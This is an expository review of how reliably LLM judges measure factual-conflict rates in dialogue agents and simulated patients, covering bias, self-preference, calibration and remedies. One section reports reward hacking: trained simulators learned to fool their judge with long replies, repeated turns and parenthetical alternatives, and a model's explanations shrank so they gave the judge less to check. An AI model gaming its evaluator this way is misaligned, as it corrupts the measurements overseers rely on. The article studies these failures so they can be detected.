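*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small human-labelled set with a much larger judged one. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together by finding the values that best fit both sets of labels, within limits on how bad the judge can be. Reasonable limits could rule out some of the extreme corrections that a small validation sample produces, but incorrect limits will make the estimate wrong.

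The physician audit in *GPAgentBench-2K* gives a rate that does not depend on a judge. Two senior physicians read 32 conversations, two from each of the 16 models that the benchmark tested as doctors. They rated 96.9% of the simulated patient's turns as consistent with the record, which leaves 3.1% inconsistent. Oversights by the physicians could still affect this figure. It counts unsupported details as well as contradictions, so it is not comparable with TeleMedBench's 0.46% to 2.11%.

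The physicians' figure is also imprecise. The benchmark limits conversations to ten turns, so the physicians saw at most about 320 patient turns. Ten inconsistent turns out of 320 would give a 95% interval of 1.7% to 5.7%, and the interval would be wider if several errors came from the same conversation.

The 3.1% may also be a share of conversations rather than turns. The audit's percentages for consistency, realism and adherence to the assigned persona exactly match 31, 30 and 28 out of 32, although the first two are supposed to be shares of turns. If 3.1% means one conversation in 32, the interval runs from 0.6% to 15.7%. The physicians' reported kappa of 0.98 doesn't fit either reading. With so few inconsistent turns, a single disagreement among 320 would lower it to about 0.95.

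Estimating the rate takes many more labels when conflicts are rarer. If the true rate is 0.5%, close to Gemini's figure for the TeleMedBench simulator, a sample of 200 turns has a 37% chance of containing no conflicts. It takes about 600 turns to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and about 3,100 to estimate the rate to within 0.25 percentage points.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies far rarer failures, some occurring only a few times in 100,000 outputs. When the researchers used their labels on ordinary random samples, they found no failures for most of the models they tested. Their method labels about 1,000 outputs produced under conditions that make failures more common, then uses those labels to estimate the original rate. Most of its estimates were close to the rates from direct counts, and most of the others were only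 slightly off. Programs could check each output for failure in those experiments, but people would still have to do the labeling for conflicts in dialogue.

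## Comparing agents by their judged conflict rates

Researchers often care less about an agent's exact conflict rate than about whether it is lower than another agent's. If the same judge grades both agents, its errors might seem to cancel out. The usual argument for such a comparison has four premises:

1. The judge agrees well with human raters on a validation sample.
2. The sample resembles the outputs being compared.
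3. The judge errs equally often on each agent, with the same sensitivity and the same specificity.
4. Nobody tuned either agent on the judge's verdicts.

If all four hold, the agent with the lower judged rate contradicts its source less often, apart from chance variation. The judged gap may still be smaller than the true gap, as in the earlier example of agents with true rates of 2% and 8%, but the order won't reverse.

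### Good agreement can hide large errors

Judges that agree equally well with people can produce very different rates. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five automatic checkers on 11 datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. On one set of summaries, two of the checkers, GPT-4 Turbo and a small specialized model, had the same balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). But GPT-4 Turbo's estimate of how much room the summarizers had to improve was 12.3 percentage points too low, while the small model's was 11.2 points too high.

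Either checker could rank the summarizers correctly if it were equally wrong about all of them. For a comparison, then, good agreement on a sample matters much less than whether the judge's errors are consistent across agents. For the same reason, one agent's rate from one judge can't be compared with another agent's rate from a different judge.

Good agreement may not carry over to new material either, or even to another question about the same answers. GPT-4 Turbo understated error rates on that set of summaries but overstated them on another collection, RAGTruth. The judge that Farinas and colleagues used for their exam-policy bot nearly matched the human average for groundedness but scored correctness 0.2 points higher than people did on a 0-to-2 scale.

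The remedy is to draw the validation sample from the outputs being compared, with some from every agent. Labelling is expensive, so researchers often label outputs from only one agent. They then have no evidence about whether the judge treats the others the same way.

### When the judge errs more on one agent

Suppose two simulated patients each contradict their records in 2% of turns, and the judge catches 90% of the conflicts from both. The first patient gives short, literal answers, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its turns without conflicts. The second is chattier and paraphrases, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of its turns without conflicts. Their judged conflict rates would be 2.8% and 4.7%, although they are equally faithful. If the first patient's true rate were 3%, its judged rate would be 3.7%, and the judge would wrongly rank it as more faithful than the second.

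The judge would agree with people on about 98% of all turns, so its overall agreement would not reveal the problem. A researcher would need roughly 760 clean turns from each patient to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 99% and 97% specificity.

Godbole and Jia found a larger difference in real data. On news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models and by only 0.8 points for larger ones. Equally faithful small and large models would therefore have looked about 6.5 points apart.

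Wording may be part of the reason. All five checkers were more likely to reject a supported claim if it used few of the document's words, and to accept an unsupported claim if it used many. In summaries, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most words with the document. Checkers could therefore miss more errors from an agent that copies its source closely than from one that paraphrases.

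Correcting each agent's rate with its own human labels would solve this, but correcting it with another agent's labels can make the estimate much worse. Godbole and Jia tried a Rogan–Gladen-type correction, estimating a checker's error rates on one system and applying them to five others. When they calibrated on the most faithful system, the average error on one set of news summaries rose from 4.5 to 65.6 percentage points. That system had made too few unsupported claims for them to estimate the checker's error rates reliably.

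### Two judges of the same texts

A judge can also treat different kinds of source differently. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models are less faithful to data that conflict with what they have learned. They turned questions and answers about local Czech and Slovak topics into lists of simple facts, then made a counterfactual version of each list by swapping in other real names, places or dates, and a fictional version by using invented ones.

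Nine open-weight models then wrote up the lists as sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language spoken in Germany. The models had to repeat the data whether or not it was true. One list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the real year, 1620, which counts as a factual conflict.

The models produced 102,492 texts, and two judges scored all of them for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Kochelka and colleagues compared the scores for lists that existed in factual, counterfactual and fictional versions. Kimi K3 scored the counterfactual texts 0.049 points lower than the factual ones, and the fictional texts 0.030 points lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview graded the same texts and scored the counterfactual ones 0.177 points lower than the factual ones, a difference more than three times as large as Kimi's. The researchers would have concluded that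 the models were almost equally faithful to false data if they had used only Kimi, but would have reported a clear weakness if they had used only DeepSeek.

The judges' lists of specific errors differed even more. Kochelka and colleagues also asked each model whether the data were factual, counterfactual or fictional. In texts by the two largest models, DeepSeek found unsupported information in 3.2% of those based on data the models had called factual and 10.7% of those based on data they had called counterfactual. Kimi found it in 0.6% and 0.7%. The researchers consider these error labels less stable than the scores, but many studies of agents report this kind of rate.

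Human labels showed that even Kimi, the better judge, was not neutral. The researchers labelled 648 texts themselves. Kimi's scores were higher than theirs for every kind of data, but not by the same amount:

| Data | Kimi's average score minus the human average |
|---|---|
| Factual | +0.35 |
| Fictional | +0.25 |
| Counterfactual | +0.16 |

Kimi was therefore 0.19 points more lenient towards factual data than counterfactual data, almost four times the penalty its scores had shown for counterfactual data. Poor texts made up a larger share of the labelled set than of the full set, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the true penalty. But Kimi's leniency could explain all of the small penalty in its scores.

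Overall agreement with human raters did not reveal Kimi's leniency. Kimi's weighted kappa with the human labels was 0.71, both on the 540 texts the researchers had used to tune the judge's prompt and on 108 new ones. DeepSeek's kappa was 0.555 on the first set, where 81% of its scores were within one point of the human score, and fell to 0.350 on the second. The fall was a good reason to distrust DeepSeek, but it did not show which data DeepSeek favoured. The researchers found Kimi's leniency by comparing its scores with human scores separately for each kind of data.

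The study found little sign that the judges marked down statements they believed to be false. Kimi mistook 44% of the factual texts for counterfactual ones, and DeepSeek mistook 45% of the counterfactual texts for factual ones. Neither was harsher than people on the texts it took to be counterfactual. The cause of the uneven scores is therefore still unclear.

The judges also penalized omissions and text in the wrong language, so these scores are not conflict rates. Upper Sorbian made up a quarter of the texts but 80% of the cases in which one judge gave a 1 and the other a 5. Each human label came from a single author. Even so, the same problem could easily affect a comparison of two agents with different sources, such as a support bot for a famous shop and a simulated patient with an invented record.

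### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also be kinder to text from its own model family. This is hard to measure because a judge that scores its own answers highly may simply write better answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate the two explanations with a regression, which can be written in simplified form as:

judge's score = a + b × human score + s + f

Here *a* is the judge's general leniency and *b* is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The bonus *s* is added only if the judge wrote the answer, and the bonus *f* only if another model from its family did. In their example, *a* is zero, *b* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to the one from an unrelated model.

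Nine models answered 596 prompts and then graded all the answers, which people also rated. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Self-preference varied by criterion. On faithfulness, Llama 3 8B was much harsher on its own answers than on other models', while Mistral Large favoured its own answers more than it did on other criteria. A judge's average self-preference across several criteria is therefore a poor predictor of its self-preference when checking for conflicts.

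The self-preference bonuses were small, but so were the differences between the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the bonus. A judge of conflicts that passed an extra 2% of turns from its own model family could hide most of the conflicts of an agent with a true conflict rate of 2%.

The method assumes that people and judges measure the same thing. In this study, the human raters answered a different question about faithfulness from the one in the judges' prompt, so part of the estimated bias on that criterion could come from the wording. However, the overall results were similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with scores from judges from other model families. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the estimates don't apply directly to current judges.

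If the judge can't come from a different family than either agent, the researcher can estimate the bonus from human labels and subtract it.

### Recorded and machine-written consultations

Even a judge from another model family might score machine-written dialogue higher than real speech. This matters for any claim that a simulated patient is as faithful as a human actor. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026) recorded 240 consultations in which French medical students practised for their clinical exams, playing the doctor, the patient and the examiner. They also generated 792 consultations with language models and had GPT-4o-mini score both kinds.

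| Measure | Recorded | Generated, range across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the patient's sheet that came up | 43.6% | 47.3% to 52.2% |
| Examination criteria the doctor met | 68.6% | 74.8% to 87.5% |
| Fluency, out of 5 | 3.79 | 3.98 to 4.35 |
| Coherence, out of 5 | 3.91 | 4.20 to 4.42 |

The figures for the generated dialogues come from the basic setup, without extra checks on the patient's replies. Bonzi and colleagues suggest that the judge may favour machine-written style, but they did not test this, and there are more ordinary explanations. The simulated doctors worked from a script based on the examination criteria, while the students sometimes forgot to ask something, and a patient who is asked fewer questions mentions fewer facts. Real speech also contains hesitations, which reasonably lower a score for fluency.

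Human ratings don't settle the comparison between agents. Six people rated 12 of the consultations, with two raters per consultation, but they barely agreed on naturalness, fluency or coherence. They correctly identified whether a consultation was recorded or generated in only 14 of 24 attempts.

GPT-4o-mini graded consultations generated by four models, itself among them, and gave its own the highest average score on four of the seven measures, including naturalness and coherence. This could reflect self-preference or good dialogue. Bonzi and colleagues play down the possibility of favouritism because the model did not come first overall, but they warn that this does not rule out bias.

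Researchers could test the effect of style directly by removing the hesitations and repetitions from recorded consultations and checking that every claim had stayed the same. If the judge then found fewer conflicts, it would be responding to style.

### Large differences usually survive

The best evidence for judged comparisons also comes from Godbole and Jia. They took pairs of systems from eight datasets and checked whether each pair differed significantly according to the human labels and according to the automatic checker. GPT-4 Turbo got an average of 26% of the pairs wrong, and the best specialized checker got 20% wrong. But the checkers' only errors were missing a significant difference or finding one that the human labels did not support, and none of them reversed a significant difference.

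This is reassuring, but most of the pairs were too close for the human labels to separate, so there were few chances for a reversal. The finding is also of little use for comparing two good agents whose conflict rates are one or two points apart.

In Kochelka and colleagues' study, the two judges likewise ranked the nine models almost identically, swapping only the second and third, although they disagreed about the effect of false data. Average scores ranged from about 3.5 to nearly 5, so most models were far enough apart for either judge to order them. In the leak study described earlier, changing the judge did not change the ranking of 15 agents.

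### Agents trained on the judge's verdicts

Training an agent against a judge can lower the agent's judged conflict rate in two ways. The agent may contradict its source less often, or it may learn to write replies with conflicts that the judge does not detect.

Earlier automatic metrics were easy to exploit. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries. This raised the scores from several specialized metrics by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting real errors did. Adding a statement that the summary matched the document raised one metric's score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4 from 0.33 to 0.76.

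Such phrases hardly affected GPT-4o-mini when it was prompted as a judge. But when the source was false, it sometimes scored a true but unsupported summary above a false one that matched the source. This happened in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake when the source was true. An agent rewarded by such a judge could occasionally benefit from correcting its source.

A model trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses even if no one is looking for them. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a small Qwen model as the judge while training a dialogue simulator. The simulator learned to give very long replies, repeat recent turns word for word and offer several possible replies in parentheses. Blocking some of these tricks led to new ones. All of them worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training.

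Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge of consistency to train simulated mental-health patients, which had tended to seem cured after a few turns. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model decided whether each reply fitted the patient's description, and the patient model received a reward for each reply that did. Judged consistency rose by 37.6%.

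Abdulhai and colleagues evaluated the trained models mainly by the same judgement that had supplied the reward. They report that human ratings of ten conversations from these models also showed an improvement, which is useful but limited support. Before training, the judge had agreed with people on 88% of the patient items, but the trained patient may make different kinds of errors. The researchers also acknowledge that the reward could penalize a patient for believable changes, such as gradually feeling better.

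Vague or very short answers can also lower a judged conflict rate, because they give the judge less to check. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for classifying content correctly, and its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Measured factual errors fell, but the researchers concluded that the explanations were no better grounded in the moderation policy. A comparison of simulated patients should therefore report both the conflict rate and the number of checkable claims for each one.

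Training for faithfulness may still bring real improvements. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), rewarding a medical question-answering agent only for correct answers raised the rate of fabricated justifications from 16.5% to 31.8%. Adding a faithfulness requirement to the reward lowered it to 4.7% without reducing accuracy. The researchers measured faithfulness with an automatic entailment check, which they say can miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats.

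The most informative experiment compares training with and without the judge. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained models to answer questions from several passages and show their reasoning. Their method, CRAFT, rewards correct answers, correct citations and the right format, all of which a program can check. It adds a reward from a Qwen judge, which also supplied the main faithfulness scores. On the hardest of the three benchmarks, the judge passed these shares of the reasoning:

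| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Reasoning the judge passed |
|---|---|
| Before training | 58.5% |
| Trained without the judge's reward | 82.0% |
| Trained with it | 83.9% |

More than 90% of the improvement came without any training on the judge's verdicts, so that part can't have come from learning what the judge passes. The last 1.9 points are less certain. Two people checked 500 outputs from the fully trained model. They found that the cited passages didn't support the reasoning in 108 outputs, but the judge passed 25 of those. Overall, the judge passed 80.0% of the outputs on this question and the people passed 78.4%, a difference of 1.6 points.

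The judge may have been just as lenient before the model was trained on its verdicts, in which case the 1.9 points would be a real improvement. The researchers could test this by having people check outputs from the version trained without the judge. Using another judge that played no part in training would take less work, but it could make some of the same mistakes as the first.

### When the judge changes

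Comparisons over time also require the same judge. Suppose a judge put a support bot's conflict rate at 4% last year. The provider has since withdrawn that judge, and a new one puts the latest version of the bot at 5%. The bot may have become worse, or the new judge may flag turns that the old one would have passed.

The researcher can settle this by having the new judge regrade last year's transcripts. If it puts the old version at 6%, the bot has probably improved:

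| Version of the bot | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 4% | 6% |
| This year's | Not available | 5% |

A researcher can score the old bot's transcripts with the new judge even if the old judge is no longer available, provided they kept the transcripts and the source documents as they were at the time. They can also reuse any human labels to test the new judge on the same validation sample. Without the transcripts, they would have to run the old bot on the questions again, and the model it ran on may no longer be available either.

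OpenAI's deprecation notices give shutdown dates for particular models and dated versions, so readers can't tell whether a judge is still available if a paper calls it only "GPT-4". Godbole and Jia give the exact version of GPT-4 Turbo they used, gpt-4-0125-preview. A general model name can be less stable, because a provider may point it to a newer version while the researcher's code stays the same.

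Scores from a provider's suggested replacement may not be comparable with the old ones, even if the replacement is a better model. Even the three recent judges of TeleMedBench's simulated patient disagreed widely about its conflict rate. Open-weight judges avoid forced retirement because researchers can keep a copy of the weights, but researchers still need to record the prompt and settings, including the numerical precision, which may vary between hosting services.

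Regrading old transcripts with the new judge puts both versions of an agent on the same scale, but the judge may be biased toward one of them. If only the newer version runs on a model from the judge's family, self-preference could be mistaken for improvement.

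## Ways to bring a judge closer to human raters

Statistical correction adjusts a judge's reported rate but leaves its individual verdicts unchanged. Researchers can also try to improve the verdicts. Most remedies mainly reduce either missed conflicts or false alarms, and some reduce one but increase the other, so the right choice depends on which error the judge makes more often.

### Splitting replies into claims

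A judge that reads a whole reply at once can miss one wrong detail among several correct ones. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, therefore split each reply into claims and check them separately. Suppose the doctor asks the simulated hospital patient about heart trouble in her family, and she answers, "Only Mum. She was 65 when she had her heart attack, and it still frightens me." The record gives the mother's age as 56 and mentions no other relatives. VISTA would grade the reply in four steps:

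1. A language model reads the reply and the conversation so far, and lists every claim, including implied ones. It also replaces pronouns with names or descriptions. This reply contains four claims: the patient's mother had a heart attack, the mother was 65 at the time, no other relative has had heart trouble, and the heart attack still frightens the patient.
2. The model checks each claim against the record and against what it has already accepted from earlier turns. It marks the heart attack as verified and the other three claims as unverifiable.
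3. It sorts the unverifiable claims. The age is "contradicted", the claim about other relatives is "lacking evidence", and the fear is "out of scope", the label for feelings and opinions. A fourth label, "abstention", covers answers such as "I don't know".
4. It saves the verified and out-of-scope claims as background for grading the next reply.

Only the mother's age would count towards a factual-conflict rate.

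Lewis and colleagues tested eight models on four dialogue benchmarks. The task was to flag any reply with at least one unverifiable claim, and the comparison was with a plain judge that read the whole reply. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models:

| Benchmark | GPT-5, plain judge | GPT-5 with VISTA | Qwen3 32B, plain judge | Qwen3 32B with VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 57.4% | 60.2% | 46.4% | 64.4% |
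| BEGIN | 70.0% | 87.2% | 46.8% | 80.6% |
| FaithDial | 64.7% | 79.5% | 35.9% | 75.7% |
| FADE | 59.5% | 63.4% | 47.7% | 64.8% |

VISTA beat the plain judge in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by a wider margin with open-weight models. However, only VISTA's prompts contained worked examples. With DeepSeek V3 on FaithDial, VISTA scored 81.7% and the plain judge 55.5%. Without the examples, VISTA scored 70.2%, so the examples could account for 11.5 points of the 26.2-point gap. Strict graders also have an advantage on FaithDial. If the test sample resembles the full collection, in which 71.4% of answers were hallucinated, a judge that flagged every answer would score about 71%.

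Splitting a summary into claims may not help a strong judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared checking claims with grading whole summaries across four datasets. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy averaged 73.0% when it checked claims, and 76.6% or 77.4%, depending on the prompt, when it graded whole summaries. A small trained detector did better on claims (68.8%) than on whole summaries (62.5%). GPT-4o's prompts differed in other ways too, so splitting may not be the only reason for its lower score on claims.

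Splitting can also remove the context that makes a claim false. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, one claim is that the assistant's brother lives out of town and another is that the assistant's brother lives in the city. Separately, they could describe two brothers, but the conversation shows that they conflict. In a test on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a self-contradiction, GPT-5 detected 86.8% of the contradictions as a plain judge and only 15.2% with VISTA, with about the same number of false alarms either way.

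These were conflicts between two of a speaker's own statements, so the result may not hold for conflicts with a source. The main benchmarks provide little evidence about the latter, because people found only eight contradictions among the 888 claims they labelled. Lewis and colleagues suggest adding a final step in which a judge reads the whole conversation and looks only for contradictions.

If each claim gets its own call to the model, the patient's reply takes eight calls, compared with one for a plain judge. One call splits the reply, four verify the claims and three sort the unverifiable ones. Errors also accumulate, because one false alarm is enough to fail a reply. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of summaries graded sentence by sentence, reports that Qwen3 32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%.

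### Showing the judge labelled examples from the same source

A rubric may leave it unclear whether "about sixty" contradicts the number 56 in a record. A judge can learn how people decided such cases if its prompt includes other replies about the same record, with human labels.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected labels of this kind for summaries that ten models had written of the same short passages. Annotators marked each suspect phrase with one of three labels:

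- *Unwanted*: the passage contradicts the phrase, or the phrase is neither supported by the passage nor true.
- *Benign*: the phrase goes beyond the passage, but common knowledge or logic supports it and a reader would accept it.
- *Questionable*: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

A summary with no marked phrases is "consistent", and any other summary takes the worst label among its phrases. These labels do not translate directly into a factual-conflict rate, because "unwanted" includes unsupported statements and "benign" could include some conflicts. For instance, if a passage says that water has a smell, "water is odorless" contradicts the passage but agrees with common knowledge.

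To find difficult items, Bao and colleagues ran five automatic detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges, and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed passages with faulty text, 66 passages and 660 summaries remained. All the detectors they tested had a balanced accuracy between 45% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that poor performance comes from the selection, because several of the tested detectors were also used to choose the items.

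People found the items hard too. Annotators first worked independently, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was sometimes as low as zero. After discussion, it reached 0.75 for the "consistent" and "unwanted" labels.

Tamber and colleagues used these labels in a method called FaithJudge. To grade a summary, the judge also reads the other nine summaries of the same article, with the marked phrases, their labels and the related parts of the article. The test left out summaries labelled benign or questionable. Balanced accuracy rose for every judge in this table:

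| Judge | Best prompt without labelled examples | With labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 68.8% | 84.0% |

With the examples, o3-mini caught 81% of the unwanted summaries and passed 87% of the consistent ones. More examples improved its sensitivity and slightly lowered its specificity, so the method mainly reduces misses. If only 2% of replies contained a real conflict, false alarms at a 13% rate would far outnumber the real conflicts. The false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary replies, though, because these summaries were deliberately difficult.

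The gain was smaller on answers to questions, where balanced accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.4%. Part of the benefit may come from models making the same mistake about the same article. The judge can then recognize an error that people have already labelled, but this wouldn't help with a new kind of error.

The main drawback is that every source needs its own human labels. At nine labelled conversations per record, a benchmark with 50 patient records would need 450, and each new record would need nine more. That may be worthwhile for a fixed benchmark that will be used to test dozens of agents, but it is hardly worthwhile for a support bot whose policies change every month.

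### Testing judges before choosing one

Researchers can also use human labels to compare several judges and pick the best. *DialFork* tested five open-weight models, each with two versions of the prompt. Three of the models also had a reasoning mode, which made 13 candidates. *DialFork* compared them with human labels on three tasks, fixed the choice, and then checked it on two held-out tasks. This check is useful because the best of many candidates may have won partly by luck. It also guards against a prompt that fits only the sample used to tune it, as happened with DeepSeek in the study by Kochelka and colleagues.

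Gemma 4 was the best candidate on the first three tasks, but the researchers excluded it because it had also written the conversations. They chose Qwen3.6-35B, prompted with the same wording that the human annotators had seen. One of the judge's tasks was to decide whether an agent had carried out a secret instruction from the researchers. On 25 conversations from the two remaining tasks, the judge's agreement with the annotators (AC1) was 0.71, compared with 0.59 between annotators. The interval around 0.59 ran from 0.28 to 0.86, so the judge was not necessarily better than a person.

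The researchers also asked the judge about decoy instructions that the agent had never received. Across the whole benchmark, the judge confirmed 84% of the real instructions and only 2% of the decoys in unaltered conversations. The human labelling took about 12.6 hours, a short time for a benchmark of more than 36,000 dialogues. *DialFork* grades procedure, so a test for factual conflicts could have a different winner.

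Choosing a newer model is no substitute for this test. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, built a system that helps residents examine the environmental effects of proposed data centres, using documents, local statistics and public testimony. GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra judged whether the retrieved evidence supported the system's claims. Two people also labelled each of 185 claims:

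| Rater | Claims called unsupported | Raw agreement with human raters | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 90.0% | 0.20 |
| Human raters | 9.5% | 88.6% (with each other) | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 85.1% | 0.27 |

GPT-4o was more lenient than people and GPT-6 Astra was stricter, so switching to the newer model would have turned an underestimate of the share of unsupported claims into an overestimate. On the main benchmark of 128 claims, GPT-4o marked 1.6% as unsupported and GPT-6 Astra marked 9.4%.

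Much of the newer model's strictness came from one recurring disagreement with the human raters. GPT-6 Astra flagged 18 claims that GPT-4o had passed. Both human raters accepted 15 of them, and 11 of those 15 involved the same issue about scope. If a clearer rule had led GPT-6 Astra to accept those 11, it would have flagged 14 of the 185 claims (7.6%), slightly below the human rate. Examining where a judge disagrees with people can therefore be more useful than replacing the judge.

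### Quotations and an "unclear" option

Another remedy is to make the judge quote the source line that a reply contradicts before it gives a verdict. This should mainly reduce false alarms. A judge that flags an unusual dose from general knowledge will find no line in the record to quote, and a program can reject any flag whose quotation isn't in the source. Quoting takes little extra compute. But it can't help if the judge misses the conflict, and it doesn't suit unsupported statements, which have no contradicting line to quote.

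The closest measurement comes from mathematics, where *ProofPatch* (2026) tested a judge on whether formal statements matched their informal originals. Adding evidence from a proof-checking program to the prompt barely changed accuracy (84.5% without it, 84.0% with it), because the judge already caught most of the same errors. When the evidence could overrule the judge, it changed seven verdicts and improved five of them. This suggests that a program should check the quotations separately, though such checks can also reject correct findings, as when the text check that Goel and Gurevych added to their leak judge rejected some real leaks.

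An "unclear" option lets the judge avoid guessing, but only if the judge uses it. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo check whether an AI system's explanation contradicted a professional fact-check. The judge had to write an analysis before its verdict. It agreed with human labels 68% of the time both on a scale from 0 to 10 and with a yes-or-no answer, and 67% of the time when it could also answer "unsure", which it never did.

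Thibault and colleagues had removed the items that people found uncertain, which makes that result less surprising. Some hard cases probably remained, since two people had initially agreed on only 60% of one set of 100 explanations.

More recent models do use an "unclear" option. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain about questions on which three human annotators disagreed. But when GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 disagreed with people, they most often gave a definite answer in the opposite direction, an error that an "unclear" option would not catch.

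Researchers also have to decide how to count unclear verdicts. If a judge finds 20 conflicts in 1,000 replies and marks another 15 as unclear, its conflict rate could be from 2.0% to 3.5%. Reporting both figures is better than dropping the 15 replies, which may include some of the hardest conflicts.

### Panels of judges

Taking a majority vote among several judges can remove random errors made by individual judges. Suppose three judges each wrongly flag 3% of clean replies. The majority will wrongly flag only about 0.3% if their errors are independent, but still 3% if they always make the same errors.

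A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine of those judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On those items, 51% of the errors were false contradictions, although only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions. This matters especially for conflict rates, because a similar panel could unanimously report false conflicts.

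*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones because they shared errors. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not eliminate those shared errors.

One strong judge can also outperform a panel. When Tamber and colleagues gave labelled examples to Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, the three models' majority vote had a balanced accuracy of 80.7%, slightly above GPT-4o's 79.5%. But o3-mini alone scored 84.0%, and the panel scored only 80.2% when o3-mini was added. A panel costs several times as much as one judge, so the best reason to use a panel may be to limit self-preference when every available judge is related to at least one of the agents.

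### Small trained detectors

A small model trained specifically to find unsupported text is much cheaper to run. Tamber and colleagues compared several with prompted judges on the same four collections of summaries. These are average balanced accuracies for whole summaries, using the better of two prompts for each prompted model:

| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, 110 million parameters | Trained detector | 65.8% |
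| Bespoke-MiniCheck, 7 billion | Trained detector | 73.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Prompted judge | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 77.4% |

The smallest detector matched a prompted model more than 60 times its size, and the larger one came within four points of GPT-4o. Current prompted judges probably have a bigger lead, since these figures date from 2025. Most such detectors also target summaries, so researchers should test them on dialogue, particularly short answers such as "Yes", before relying on them. A detector could still be useful for rechecking turns that the main judge passes, with people reviewing any it flags.

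### Sending items to people

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a procedure that accepts a judge's confident verdicts and escalates the uncertain ones. This works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. But in Zahweh and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini reported high confidence in both correct and incorrect conflicts.

Disagreement within a panel is another possible signal, but it can't reveal errors that every judge shares. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all were wrong on 51. If people had reviewed only the other 659, they would have read two-thirds of the items, and 15% of the 341 they skipped would still have been mislabeled.

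Another language model may not be a good replacement for the human reviewer. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a model that helped identify items for human review agreed with the human annotator on 83.5% of decisions from JudgeBench but on only 58.0% of those from RewardBench. The researchers also warn that such a model could share the judges' weaknesses.

When conflicts are rare, people can check every flag. The judge in the earlier example of 1,000 replies flagged 67, of which 18 were real conflicts. If people review those 67 and remove the false alarms, the reported rate falls from 6.7% to 1.8%, close to the true rate of 2.0%.

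When people review only what the judge flags, a strict judge is usually better than a lenient one, because reviewers can remove its false alarms but never see the conflicts it misses. If the judge had caught only 60% of the conflicts, the rate after review would have been 1.2%.
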